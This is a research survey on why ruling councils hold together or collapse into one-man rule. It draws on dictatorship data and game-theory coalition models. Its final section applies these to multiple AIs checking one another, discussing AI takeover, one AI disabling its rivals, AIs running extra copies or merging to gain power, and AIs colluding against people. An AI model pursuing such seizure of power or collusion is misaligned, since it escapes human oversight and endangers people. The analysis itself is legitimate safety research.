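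Pooling six decades of data also hides a change over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have accounted for a smaller share of exits from power since the Cold War, while popular revolts have become more common. They think changes in Western foreign policy probably contributed to the decline in coups.

### Measuring one ruler's power

Researchers used to sort dictatorships into types, such as military, party-based or personal, and give each regime one label for its whole life. This hid exactly the change that matters here, from shared to personal rule. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, instead score each dictatorship every year on eight questions about the leader:

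- Does he choose the members of the ruling party's executive committee?
- Does that committee merely approve his decisions?
- Does he control appointments to high office?
- Has he created a new ruling party?
- Does he personally control the security police?
- Has he set up a paramilitary force loyal to himself?
- Does he promote officers for loyalty or because they belong to his own group?
- Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

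A statistical model like those used to grade tests combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1, and can give some answers more weight than others. China's score is low just after 1949, rises under Mao in the 1950s, drops after the failure of the Great Leap Forward and climbs again in the Cultural Revolution. It is mostly low again after Mao, but the data stop in 2010, before Xi took over.

Most dictators start out weak, and those who succeed in concentrating power usually begin early. About 41 per cent of regimes' first leaders increased their personal power in their first three years. On average, a first leader gained nearly 0.15 points in that time, more than twice as much as later leaders of the same regimes. Leaders who made large early gains added another 0.06 points or more between their fourth and tenth years, and the others never caught up. First leaders in the top third for personal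 power in their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for the bottom third.

Geddes and colleagues explain these differences by how united the founding group was before it took power:

| Founding group | First leaders who concentrated power within three years | Average gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Had a party before taking power | 32% | 0.089 |
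| Had no such party | 47% | 0.163 |
| Less divided military | 38% | 0.12 |
| Highly divided military | 54% | 0.23 |

United colleagues can threaten to remove a leader who takes too much. If they are divided, he can bargain with each faction separately, and each may prefer a smaller share to being shut out. Islam Karimov became leader of Soviet Uzbekistan because its powerful clans distrusted one another and thought they could control him. After independence he abolished the vice-presidency, which his chief rival held, and dismissed clan leaders a few at a time, and the other clans did not defend them. In 1998 he dismissed Jurabekov, the most powerful clan leader, but took him back a few months later, after an assassination attempt that people blamed on Jurabekov. Karimov removed him for good in 2004 and ruled until he died in 2016. Stalin's colleagues made much the same mistake as the Uzbek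 clans.

The main weakness of this research is that nobody measured unity directly. Geddes and colleagues treat an army as highly divided if the coup leader who became dictator ranked no higher than major, or if a popular uprising brought the regime to power. Only 15 per cent of dictators meet either condition. Both conditions could also lead to personal rule for other reasons. For example, a captain who overthrows his government may be unusually ambitious. The scores also come from histories, and historians who already regard someone as a strongman may be quicker to describe his acts as grabs for power. One fact can affect the answers to several of the eight questions, so the answers are not independent evidence.

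In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use the same scores and find that the average score rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010. New dictators tended to take control of the armed forces faster than the party and civilian offices. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also review studies that link personal rule to oil income, foreign backing and failed coups, all of which make a leader less dependent on his colleagues or less afraid of them.

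According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), concentrated power lengthens the life of regimes led by soldiers but shortens the life of those led by parties. The death of a dictator who held great personal power is especially likely to cause a crisis.

### Whether regular meetings help

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, give a further reason why regular meetings may stabilise a dictatorship. Without them, a leader's allies may wrongly suspect him of cheating and rebel. Boix and Svolik tested this on dictatorships since 1950 in a 2009 working paper. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for 8.47 years on average, compared with 6.06 years for those without one. After allowing for factors such as income and economic growth, a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about one-eighth of what it was without one.

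This effect is large, but it is for legislatures, not ruling councils. Boix and Svolik chose legislatures partly because a dictator may find them harder to manipulate than smaller bodies. A dictator who already feels secure may also be more willing to allow a legislature, in which case something else protects him. And a long tenure could mean that he shares power reliably or that he has brought his colleagues under his control.

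They also find that formal bodies depend on the balance of power. If one product dominates a country's exports, the ruler can control the income more easily and needs fewer allies. A dictator without a legislature had about a one in 28 chance of creating one in a given year if the country had only one export, and about a one in eight chance if its exports were varied. Oil exports showed no significant effect, although the theory implies they should.

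The Politburo under Stalin illustrates the point better than the statistics do. Its formal rules barely changed after the purges, but Stalin now decided who attended, when it met and what it discussed. As his health failed between 1950 and 1952, he was often away from Moscow. In his absence, the same men went back to orderly collective work, meeting about forty times a year as a bureau of the Council of Ministers with fixed members, agendas and areas of responsibility.

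### Why strong colleagues do not act

Several recent works, including *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), examine why some ruling groups that are strong enough to stop a leader still let him take over. In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2022) argues that even allies with a large share of power lose influence over a dictator if their interests conflict, because they cannot agree on when or how to challenge him.

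Free riding is another explanation, and it applies even when colleagues agree with one another. All of them are safer if somebody stops the leader, but whoever tries risks prison or death. When several could do it, each is tempted to wait for another to act. Adding powerful members to a council could therefore make it less able to restrain its leader.

Statistical work from 2026 tested this idea on 2,515 country-years of dictatorship since 1946, counting coup attempts in which insiders tried to replace the leader but keep the regime. The army made fewer attempts where the ruling party was strong, and party officials made fewer where the army was strong. Tanks and other heavy vehicles make a coup slower and riskier for an army, so party officials should be less able to rely on soldiers who have them. Party officials did attempt more coups as armies became more mechanised. A rise in mechanisation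 of one standard deviation, a typical difference between armies, was associated with a 12 per cent higher likelihood of an attempt by party officials.

These results fit free riding, but distrust could produce a similar pattern if each group feared that the other would side with the leader. Coup attempts are also a crude measure of resistance, because colleagues can block a leader by voting against him or stalling. The absence of a coup may also mean that they are content. The analysis includes a statistical correction for this, but contentment is hard to observe in a dictatorship.

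*Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung 2024) puts more weight on the leader's tactics. Cheung recorded the methods that 386 authoritarian leaders used between 1946 and 2004, and estimated how likely each kind of move was to follow another. The sequences were more regular than outside circumstances could explain, which suggests that small seizures of power open the way to larger ones. In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad used appointments, rule changes and new policy channels to gain control of a well-organised ruling party over about a decade. Each step may have seemed too small to justify a revolt. But a regular sequence does not prove that a leader planned it, since he may have taken each opportunity as it came.

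In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) count a deal as power-sharing only if it gives a ruler's colleagues both a share of the spoils of office, such as money and ministries, and the means to punish a ruler who takes that share back. If courts and parties are too weak to enforce the deal, armed colleagues can, but they can also use their arms to overthrow the ruler. Meng, Paine and Powell conclude that arming colleagues has an ambiguous overall effect on a ruler's survival.

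Trust between commanders may reduce this danger. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. They think this is because rebel leaders had to delegate control to their commanders during long wars, which made their later promises to share power credible. Sudan's Burhan and Hemedti, by contrast, shared power after a coup and had not built a movement together.

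### Guaranteed seats or limits on power

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) is the best broad test for democracies. It uses data from 180 countries on 19 power-sharing institutions, which it sorts into three kinds. Inclusive institutions bring several groups into government through grand coalitions, reserved posts or mutual vetoes. Dispersive institutions, such as federalism, divide power between territories. Constraining institutions limit what any officeholder can do, for example through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protection of religious freedom.

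They then examined which democracies survived between 1975 and 2015, a period in which 37 broke down:

| Kind of power-sharing | After a recent civil war | Without a recent civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Helped democracy survive | No systematic effect |
| Dispersive | Made breakdown more likely | No systematic effect |
| Constraining | Helped democracy survive | Helped democracy survive |

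Constraining institutions also did best in poor and ethnically divided countries. This fits the historical cases, where long-lived councils answered to an independent body and members usually had no armies of their own. It also fits Lebanon and Cyprus, where guaranteed seats did not prevent a breakdown. The result for federalism is harder to reconcile with Switzerland, which adopted a federal constitution the year after a civil war, though it did so long before the study's data begin.

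Constraining institutions are close to what many people mean by democracy, so the finding could be partly circular. Graham and colleagues try to avoid this by defining democracy only by free and fair elections. A government that plans to end democracy may also weaken the courts first, so weak courts could be an early symptom rather than the cause. To check this, Graham, Miller and Strøm measured institutions between one and ten years before the outcome, as reported in *Online Appendix for “Safeguarding Democracy”*. They also tried other definitions of democracy and of a recent war. But 37 breakdowns are few to divide among so many combinations of institutions and circumstances. The data also mostly record formal rules, which politicians may ignore, as they did in Cyprus.

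Countries do not adopt these institutions at random. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) finds that inclusive institutions are common after civil wars but have the weakest link to electoral democracy of the three kinds. Constraining institutions have a strong link to it but are rare in countries with current or recent wars. The institutions that seem to work best may therefore be hardest to set up in the countries that most need them.

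It is especially hard to tell whether power-sharing after a war works better than none. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie, cited by Graham and colleagues, counted 38 civil wars that ended in a negotiated settlement between 1945 and 1998. All but one of the settlements included some form of power-sharing, which leaves a single case for comparison.

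## Game-theory models of why councils shrink or hold

History offers few comparable councils, so some economists and political scientists have worked out what self-interested members would do under stated rules. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some of their models end in single rule and others in lasting power-sharing, depending on a handful of assumptions. The historical cases give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

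Gordon Tullock wrote in *Autocracy* (1987), without a formal model, that a junta "characteristically shrinks to one man". He expected one member after another to build up power and bid for control. If a member succeeds, he becomes sole ruler, and if he fails, his colleagues remove him and the junta is one man smaller. This assumes that nobody fills the empty seat, although Chile's junta gave Leigh's seat to Matthei. It also assumes that members who help to remove a colleague do not consider who will be next.

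### Why three can hold together when two cannot

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a council whose members, unlike Tullock's, look ahead. Each member has a fixed amount of power, such as guns, which everyone knows. Members take turns proposing who should rule from then on. A proposal passes if its supporters hold more than half of the council's total power, and anyone it leaves out loses his vote. The remaining members divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each would like to have fewer colleagues. Every change also carries a small penalty.

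In a council of two, the stronger member holds more than half of the power, so he expels the other. Two members can share power only if they are exactly equal, which the model excludes as too unlikely.

A larger council is stable if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable itself. If there are several such groups, the one with the least total power takes over, because its members get the biggest shares. In symbols, let γ(Z) be the combined power of a group Z, and let φ(X) be the group that ends up ruling when the council is X. Then φ(X) is whichever has the least combined power among X itself and every smaller group Z within X for which:

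γ(Z) > γ(X) − γ(Z) and φ(Z) = Z

The first condition means that Z can outvote everyone else, and the second means that Z would not break up afterwards. Because φ appears in its own definition, one has to calculate it for single rulers first, then for pairs, then for trios, and so on.

In a council of three, members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has more than half of the total of 12, but any two could expel the third. If A and B expelled C, A's share would rise from a quarter to three-sevenths. But B, the stronger of the two, would then expel A, so A foresees this and refuses. Neither A nor B will join C for the same reason, so all three remain on the council.

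If a fourth member with a power of 7.5 joins the members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, those three can together outvote him. They know that they would be stable without him, so they expel him. Acemoglu and colleagues write that no winning coalition including the fourth member would be stable. This is a slip, since he could form a stable coalition with the members with powers of 3 and 5, who could together still outvote him. The result stands because those two get larger shares with the member with a power of 4 as their partner than with him.

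The strongest member could not avoid expulsion by raising his power, even to 11.5. He would do better to cut it to 4.5. He would then be weaker than the member with power 5, so the members with powers 3 and 4 would prefer him as a partner and expel that member instead. Lepidus also gave up most of his soldiers and still lost his place, but he had handed them to his two colleagues, which made them stronger.

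*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives a fourth council member a power of 10 and reports a comparison with Beria, whom his colleagues removed after Stalin's death. It adds that a council whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is stable, and suggests thinking of the strongest member as Stalin. The other four could narrowly outvote him, but the member with 10 will not help because he would be expelled next. Once the strongest member dies, the other three expel the member with 10. This matches the order of events in 1953, though anyone can pick suitable numbers afterwards. It also portrays Stalin as a partner who shared the benefits in proportion to power, which hardly describes his last years.

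Chile's junta fits the model less well. In 1978 the navy and police commanders helped Pinochet, the junta's strongest member, to remove Leigh, although the model implies that they should have feared being removed next. They may have felt safe because another air force general took over Leigh's seat and veto, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Short-sighted members and outside votes

Tullock's prediction comes true if members care only about the present. In a council of three with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members expel the strongest, and then the middle member expels the weakest and rules alone. The weakest member sides with the middle one because a weaker partner leaves him a larger share. Stalin's colleagues behaved much like this in the 1920s, though they may have misjudged who was most dangerous rather than ignored the future.

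The result also changes if expelled members keep their votes, as opposition parties do in a parliament. 3 and 4 can then safely form a government without 5, because 3 and 5 would outvote 4 if he tried to remove 3. Acemoglu and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that ruling groups should be larger in dictatorships than in democracies, though they warn that a dictatorship may start with a narrower circle of possible rulers.

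This version helps explain why some pairs lasted for centuries. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the same economists argue that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The consuls of Rome, the kings of Sparta and the captains of San Marino all ruled in pairs, but a powerful body outside each pair could take sides. Once Lepidus was gone, Antony and Octavian had no such body above them, and they fought.

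### When the stronger side can lose

In the model so far, the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn make the outcome of a fight uncertain. If the attackers have combined power a and the defenders d, the attackers win with probability:

a^α / (a^α + d^α)

The number α measures how reliably the stronger side wins a fight. A side with 60 per cent of the power wins 60 per cent of the time if α is 1, 69 per cent if it is 2, and almost always if it is 20. Losers get nothing. Two members can agree to attack the third, or one can attack another alone. If one attacks alone, the remaining member can join either side or wait.

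Once only two members are left, the stronger one attacks if α is above 1, because his chance of winning exceeds his peacetime share. Any fight therefore eventually ends in single rule. Members all know this but may still want to start a fight.

Suppose that three members have powers of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, which are also their shares in peacetime. If α is 2 and the two weaker members attack the strongest, they win with a probability of 0.74. The weakest then has a 0.45 chance of beating his former ally, so his overall chance of ending up as sole ruler is 0.74 × 0.45, or about 0.34. That is better than the 0.30 he has now. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

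| What happens | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| α = 2, the two weaker members attack the strongest | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| α = 20, the two weaker members attack the strongest | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| α = 20, the middle member attacks the strongest and the weakest waits | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

At α = 2, any two of the three members would gain by attacking the third. Near-equality makes this council less stable because each partner has a fair chance in the second fight.

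At α = 20 the weakest member would refuse a pact with the middle member against the strongest, because he would almost certainly lose to his ally afterwards. But the middle member can attack the strongest without the weakest member's agreement. Once he does, the weakest has a 0.13 chance of ruling alone if he joins the attack and a 0.03 chance if he waits. He therefore joins, which raises the middle member's chance of ruling alone to 0.87.

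Most councils of three fail because protection against one of these dangers increases the other. Weak members are willing to enter pacts when fights are unpredictable (low α), but when fights are predictable (high α) they avoid pacts and can be forced into an alliance. With powers of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, the weakest member gains from a pact until α is almost 9, and above that the middle member can force him into an alliance, so this council is not stable at any α above 1. Polborn and Polborn find stable councils only where α is moderate and the members differ a good deal in strength, and practically none above α = 20. In the stable councils, the two weaker members together are typically only just stronger than the strongest.

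That last result is surprising because a high α means that the stronger side nearly always wins, as in the first model, yet councils of three are usually stable there. Chance therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The first model requires a majority to act against a colleague, whereas in the second one member can start a war and leave the others to pick sides. The first model is closer to a council that votes on expulsions, and the second to one whose members command separate armies. In Yemen, for example, Zubaidi's offensive split the council into two equal camps within weeks.

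### Costs of fighting

Polborn and Polborn assume that a fight harms only the losers, and that members value a 45 per cent share as much as a 45 per cent chance of everything. Most people would prefer the certain share, especially if losing might mean death, so real councils may be more stable than those in the model.

Destruction in battle can deter two members from fighting each other and so expose a third to attack. Members with powers of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 keep the peace at α = 2.2 when battles destroy nothing. If every battle destroys part of what the winner gains, and evenly matched battles destroy the most, the two strong members would no longer fight each other because they would lose too much. The strongest can then safely attack the weakest while the middle member waits, and can expect about 0.52 instead of 0.50.

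Without such costs, the strongest member attacks alone only if α is between about 1.2 and 2 and one of the others is willing to wait. Polborn and Polborn think this describes Octavian's removal of Lepidus while Antony stood aside. The broad outline fits, but Lepidus lost because his soldiers changed sides, whereas in the model power never passes between members without a fight.

The two models were also built to explain different outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues say that most non-democracies are in practice run by several leaders, while Polborn and Polborn follow Tullock in thinking that lasting power-sharing among equals is very rare. Each model produces the outcome its builders already took to be normal, so that match is weak evidence for either. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a recent survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), cites research arguing that "winner-take-all" is a misleading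 description because in many regimes no faction can defeat the others. Egorov and Sonin helped build the first model, so their survey is not independent support for it, but Geddes, Wright and Frantz's scores for dictatorships also show that a majority of first leaders did not concentrate power in their first three years.

### Taking power in small steps

Both coalition models assume that everybody knows how strong everybody else is. Stalin's colleagues did not know this, and he gained strength through appointments long before he expelled most of them. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a leader who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

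The allies cannot see exactly what the leader is doing, and a coup may fail. They may tolerate a small or suspected grab for power because a revolt would risk much more than they have lost. But each grab that goes unpunished makes the leader stronger and the next revolt less likely to succeed. If he keeps getting away with it, eventually the allies will not resist even an obvious violation, because resistance is hopeless. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the threat of a coup still restrains the leader, and "established" once it no longer does.

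A related model by Boix and Svolik shows why the threat fades. An ally who stays loyal receives a share b of the benefits if the leader survives, and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger expects a reward θ, but suffers a punishment r if the rebellion fails. It succeeds only if more than a proportion ρ* of the allies take part. Each ally has a slightly different idea of what the challenger is offering, so nobody can be sure what the others will do. An ally who is just undecided treats every level of participation as equally likely, which makes the chance of failure ρ*. Allies therefore rebel only if:

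θ > ρ*(b + r)

Suppose the leader pays each ally 0.5 and the punishment is 1. If a rebellion needs 40 per cent of the allies, a challenger has to offer more than 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If the leader becomes strong enough that a rebellion needs 80 per cent, the challenger has to offer more than 1.2. Even if the leader then stopped paying his allies, the challenger would have to offer more than 0.8, so a strong leader who breaks his promise to pay can be safer than a weaker one who keeps it.

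A leader can become irreplaceable before he can rule alone. Suppose a government needs at least 60 per cent of the power in the country. A leader with 30 per cent needs allies, who could find enough support elsewhere to govern without him. At 45 per cent he still needs allies, but everyone else together has only 55 per cent, too little to govern without him. His colleagues therefore lose the ability to replace him once he passes 40 per cent, although he needs their support until he reaches 60.

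The gradual-seizure model fits Brezhnev and Karimov better than either coalition model does, because both men removed rivals a few at a time while their own positions improved. It fits Bonaparte badly, since he was not a member of the Directory and took power in two days. The model does not imply that most leaders succeed, because every grab for power carries some risk of a coup. Colleagues removed most of the dictators whom Svolik counted as losing power by force.

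The leader's power may also stop growing if he knows at what point his colleagues will resist. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler who gets occasional chances to become stronger and an opposition that gets occasional chances to fight. Technology and geography set a ceiling on how strong the ruler can become. If that ceiling is neither very high nor very low, the two sides can settle on a lower limit, which the ruler respects because crossing it would start a war. Otherwise, he cannot credibly promise to restrain himself.

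In this model, raising the ceiling on a ruler's power can make him easier to restrain. If he could become really dangerous, the opposition has more reason to carry out its threat when he crosses the limit. But several limits could work, and the two sides may not settle on the same one. Unless the ceiling is fairly low, mutual suspicion can cause a war that both could have avoided. Burhan and Hemedti may have been in this position before April 2023, since each had reason to fear what the other would do once their forces merged.

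### What a council lets its members see

If allies tolerate a leader's grabs because they cannot tell what is happening, regular meetings should help them. In Boix and Svolik's model, a leader can cheat by keeping more than his agreed share or by understating how much there is to share. In bad times, his allies receive nothing even if he is honest, so they can mistake bad luck for theft.

A council with fixed members and accepted rules gives the leader's allies simple warning signs, such as a cancelled meeting or a decision he took alone. An honest leader then has less to fear from his allies, so he may accept a council that limits him.

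Boix and Svolik doubt that such institutions work mainly by giving people a shared signal to act on, as some scholars think. They argue that when defeat could be fatal, allies consider who has the power to win before they consider whether everyone noticed the violation. In Chile, Leigh understood what the decree making Pinochet president meant, but he signed it once his colleagues had. Xi's removal of presidential term limits in 2018 was just as easy to see, and his colleagues did not stop him.

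### Enforcement by institutions or by force

A council needs some means of punishing a member who breaks the rules. Meng and colleagues distinguish enforcement by institutions from enforcement by force. In the first, a ruler gives a court, party or legislature real control over decisions, which he can take back only with effort. In the second, he leaves his partners with arms or senior military posts, so breaking the deal risks a fight. The two can overlap when a council helps its members organise a violent response.

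If institutions are too weak to hold a ruler to his promise, his partners have no reason to believe it. If institutions are strong, a small concession may grow until he has given away much more than he intended, so he may refuse to make it. Handing out jobs or money does not solve this. Meng and colleagues give the example of the Gulf monarchies, whose citizens receive well-paid public posts but gain no power to stop the ruler from changing the terms.

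When partners are armed, a power-sharing deal depends on three conditions. The partners must be able to punish a ruler who cheats, they must be willing to leave him alone if he doesn't, and he must prefer giving up power to the alternative. South Sudan failed on the first, because Machar's remaining troops were too far from the capital to protect him. Yemen failed on the second, because Zubaidi had enough troops to punish his colleagues but used them to seize territory. Sudan failed on the third in 2021, when the generals threw out the civilians because they could keep power without them at little immediate risk.

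Chile's junta met all three conditions for most of its existence, since the smaller services could restrain the army but had little hope of replacing it. None of the models explains why the commanders were in that position, because each starts from an assumption about the members' strength or the limits on its growth. In Chile, that strength and those limits came from armed services that had existed long before the coup.

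## What the record says about AIs that check one another

Nobody has put several highly capable AIs in charge of protecting humanity, so there is no AI case to compare with Rome or Chile. The record consists of a long-running debate about whether one AI would come to dominate the others, a simple model of how that might happen, and some experiments with groups of chatbots. AIs differ from consuls and generals in ways that affect power-sharing, so the historical cases help with some parts of this debate more than others.

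### Whether the first AI would shut out the rest

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build an AI far more capable than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. Wu (2022) reviews Bostrom's reasons in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. Members of a large organisation often put their own interests first and sometimes leak its secrets, whereas every part of an AI could share the same goals. Human leaders with such an advantage may also hold back because they are unsure they would succeed or are content with less than total power. Bostrom thought an AI would be less restrained by these concerns.

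His case depends heavily on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote his example of a project with a six-month lead, whose AI takes a year to go from human ability to far beyond it. Progress is slow for the first nine months and fast for the last three, once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leading project therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stage.

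Wu replies that a lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Rivals also need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the power to dominate. These replies show that rule by one AI is not certain, but they are little help in estimating how likely it is.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented under *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 reading-group post by KatjaGrace, that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became a thousand times more productive. He thought a decisive lead would require a fast and unexpected jump in ability, or a sudden change in which resources matter. Leading developers now spend many billions a year, so they would need a smaller jump.

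Even an AI that no single rival can match may be weaker than several rivals together. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes that AIs band together, with human help, to stop any one of them from dominating. He compares this to the way weaker members of a human group combine against a bully. The arrangement works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warns that power is often spread very unequally. The AIs might also combine against people.

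His condition is necessary, but the history of councils suggests it is not enough. In 1924 Stalin was weaker than his six colleagues combined, and he won because some of them always sided with him. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the view that coalitions will hold back a frontrunner. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Kokotajlo points out that the Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru with the help of local rebels. An ambitious AI could likewise find allies, perhaps by advising one side in a human war.

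There are also reasons to expect several AIs to persist. Training a new leading model currently takes months, which gives rivals time to catch up or form an alliance. If each improvement is harder than the one before, the leader slows down first. But an AI that could improve without a long training run might escape both limits.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. A world with a single ruling AI has a one in ten chance of going well. In a world with many AIs, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side, and people might bargain for protection as small states do within alliances. The main danger is a long war between the AIs that could kill human bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a single AI could be the better gamble if such wars were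 likely enough.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation in sole control of the most powerful AI would attract ruthless people to its top posts. With many AIs, however, more people could get hold of dangerous technology. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a government has a reason to attack first if it believes a rival's AI is about to take over the world, even if the belief is wrong. The same could happen if a council of AIs seemed about to fall under one member's control.

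### Attack time, lag and defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the race between two AIs, each of which would like to stop the other from interfering with its plans. The first AI starts preparing an attack that would disable the other permanently, which takes an attack time AT. The second reaches the same stage after a lag LT and then needs a defence time DT to make itself safe. The attack is ready at AT and the defence at LT + DT, so one AI prevails if:

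AT < LT + DT

In one of their examples, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3. They give no units, but if these are days, the defence is ready on day 18 on average, 12 days before the attack. The three times have standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, so the margin LT + DT − AT has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The attack comes first only if the margin is above zero, and the probability of that is about 0.003. In their other example, the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and the first AI is almost certain to win.

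If a government started several protective AIs at the same moment, the lag would be zero and the condition would shrink to AT < DT, so only the speed of attack compared with defence would matter. If attacks take 30 days and defences take 3, the AIs are safe from one another. If attacks take 3 days and defences take 30, starting together does not help, because whichever AI attacks first wins.

A small lead matters most when the two speeds are close. Suppose that attack and defence each take 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days. With no lead, the attack has an even chance of being ready first. A four-day lead for the attack raises that chance to about 83 per cent. Upgrading one protective AI before the others could create such a lead long after they all started. The model leaves this out because it assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack.

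It is unclear whether attack or defence would be faster. In computer security, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. If each side has time to find just one weakness out of many, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender who can search for longer may find nearly all the weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but think defenders may gain it as investment grows. Overall, they lean towards thinking that defence would be slower, which would be bad for a council of AIs.

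An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Let V be the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of leaving its rival alone. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it gains by attacking only when:

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

If an AI values a successful attack at 100 (V), not attacking at 60 (N) and a failed attack at 50 (F), it gains by attacking whenever its chance of success is more than 20 per cent. If the other AIs could punish a failed attack so severely that F fell to 0, the attacker would need a chance of more than 60 per cent. Chile's smaller services restrained the army in much the same way.

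Uncertainty also favours stability, because an AI that does not know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack and more reason to defend itself. With more than two AIs, an attacker that wants to rule alone must also beat every rival before any of them completes a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect larger groups to be more stable, whereas the coalition models yield no simple rule that larger councils last longer. The conclusions differ partly because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's attacker fights alone, while members in the coalition models can join forces against a colleague.

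### How long the lag might be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete, because rival projects fill in the gaps between levels of ability. The lag could still be long if ability grows in unpredictable jumps, since one project might make a jump well before any other.

Public test scores are only a rough guide to the lag in the model. A difference in scores does not convert directly into days or months, and developers may have stronger, unreleased AIs. A lag that seems short to people could still be too long. If an attack took days, a rival three weeks behind would have no time to defend itself. A government that wanted equal protective AIs would therefore have to start them together, and the leading developer would have to agree to wait.

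### Testing the comparison with human councils

Caesar and Stalin wanted to rule, but a protective AI might not if its developers gave it the goals they intended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model would then not apply, since it assumes that the AIs seek power. Hendrycks doubts that such restraint would last, because competing companies and armies tend to choose whichever AIs get results, including those with fewer scruples.

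A council can give way to a single ruler even if none of its members wants to rule alone. In a crisis, the public may choose to centralise power, as Uruguay's voters did in 1966. If three protective AIs disagreed during an emergency, officials might let one of them decide and never restore the others' authority. The Roman dictatorship was safe only while somebody could enforce its six-month limit.

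Human rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Lepidus lost his place when his soldiers deserted, and in 1988 the members of Chile's junta refused to sign a document giving Pinochet emergency powers. Wu argues that the parts of an AI would never betray it. If so, a rival could not win over a protective AI's forces, but no part of that AI would refuse to help it seize power either. Hendrycks is less sure of this loyalty, because when an AI delegates work to other AIs, they may have goals of their own.

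Several councils broke down after a death or a retirement, including Diocletian's college of emperors. An AI need not die, and its operators can restore it from a copy. But developers will want to update it, and each update is a kind of succession. If one company or ministry writes the updates for every protective AI, it in effect chooses every member of the council, which is much the way Stalin and the Medici gained power.

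Copying creates another problem that human councils never had. An AI with access to more computers than its colleagues could run more copies of itself and do more work. The members' equal votes would then hide differences in power, as they did among the Roman triumvirs. Two AIs might also merge, which would reduce a council of three to two without anyone being expelled. To keep a council balanced, somebody would have to control how much computing power each member had.

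Similar training may also give several AIs the same faults. Suppose that each of three AIs has a probability p of being harmful and that the council decides by majority. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are harmful is:

3p² − 2p³

With p at 10 per cent, this comes to 2.8 per cent. If all three share any fault that one of them has, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and the second and third AIs add no protection. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, nine in ten AIs are harmful. Three independent AIs would then have a harmful majority 97 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on one. A mutual veto would do better, because there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the three is safe and can object. But Bibulus's experience in 59 BC shows that an objection has little effect if nobody enforces it.

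AIs may be able to make binding promises that people cannot. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that can verify how another will behave need not trust it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave such bargains out of their model because they expect a leading AI to profit from breaking them. If binding promises were possible, some wars between AIs would be unnecessary.

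Binding promises could also make a council of three less stable, though this is an untested inference from the coalition models. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, two members refuse to expel the third because the weaker of the two expects to be next. A binding promise to share power afterwards would remove that fear, and both would gain by expelling the third. But all three could first promise never to expel anyone, so the result might depend on whether the three reached an agreement before any two did.

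Nearly all the long-lived councils answered to a body that their members did not control. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2007 that AIs could enforce a constitution on one another, because people would think too slowly to supervise them. *AgentCity* (2026) instead proposes that AI agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out and people judge disputes. This makes people the outside enforcers, but judges are a weak check if nobody has to obey them, as the case of Cyprus's constitutional court shows. The Roman Senate had more influence over the consuls because it controlled their soldiers' food and pay. The nearest equivalent for AIs would be human control of electricity and computers.

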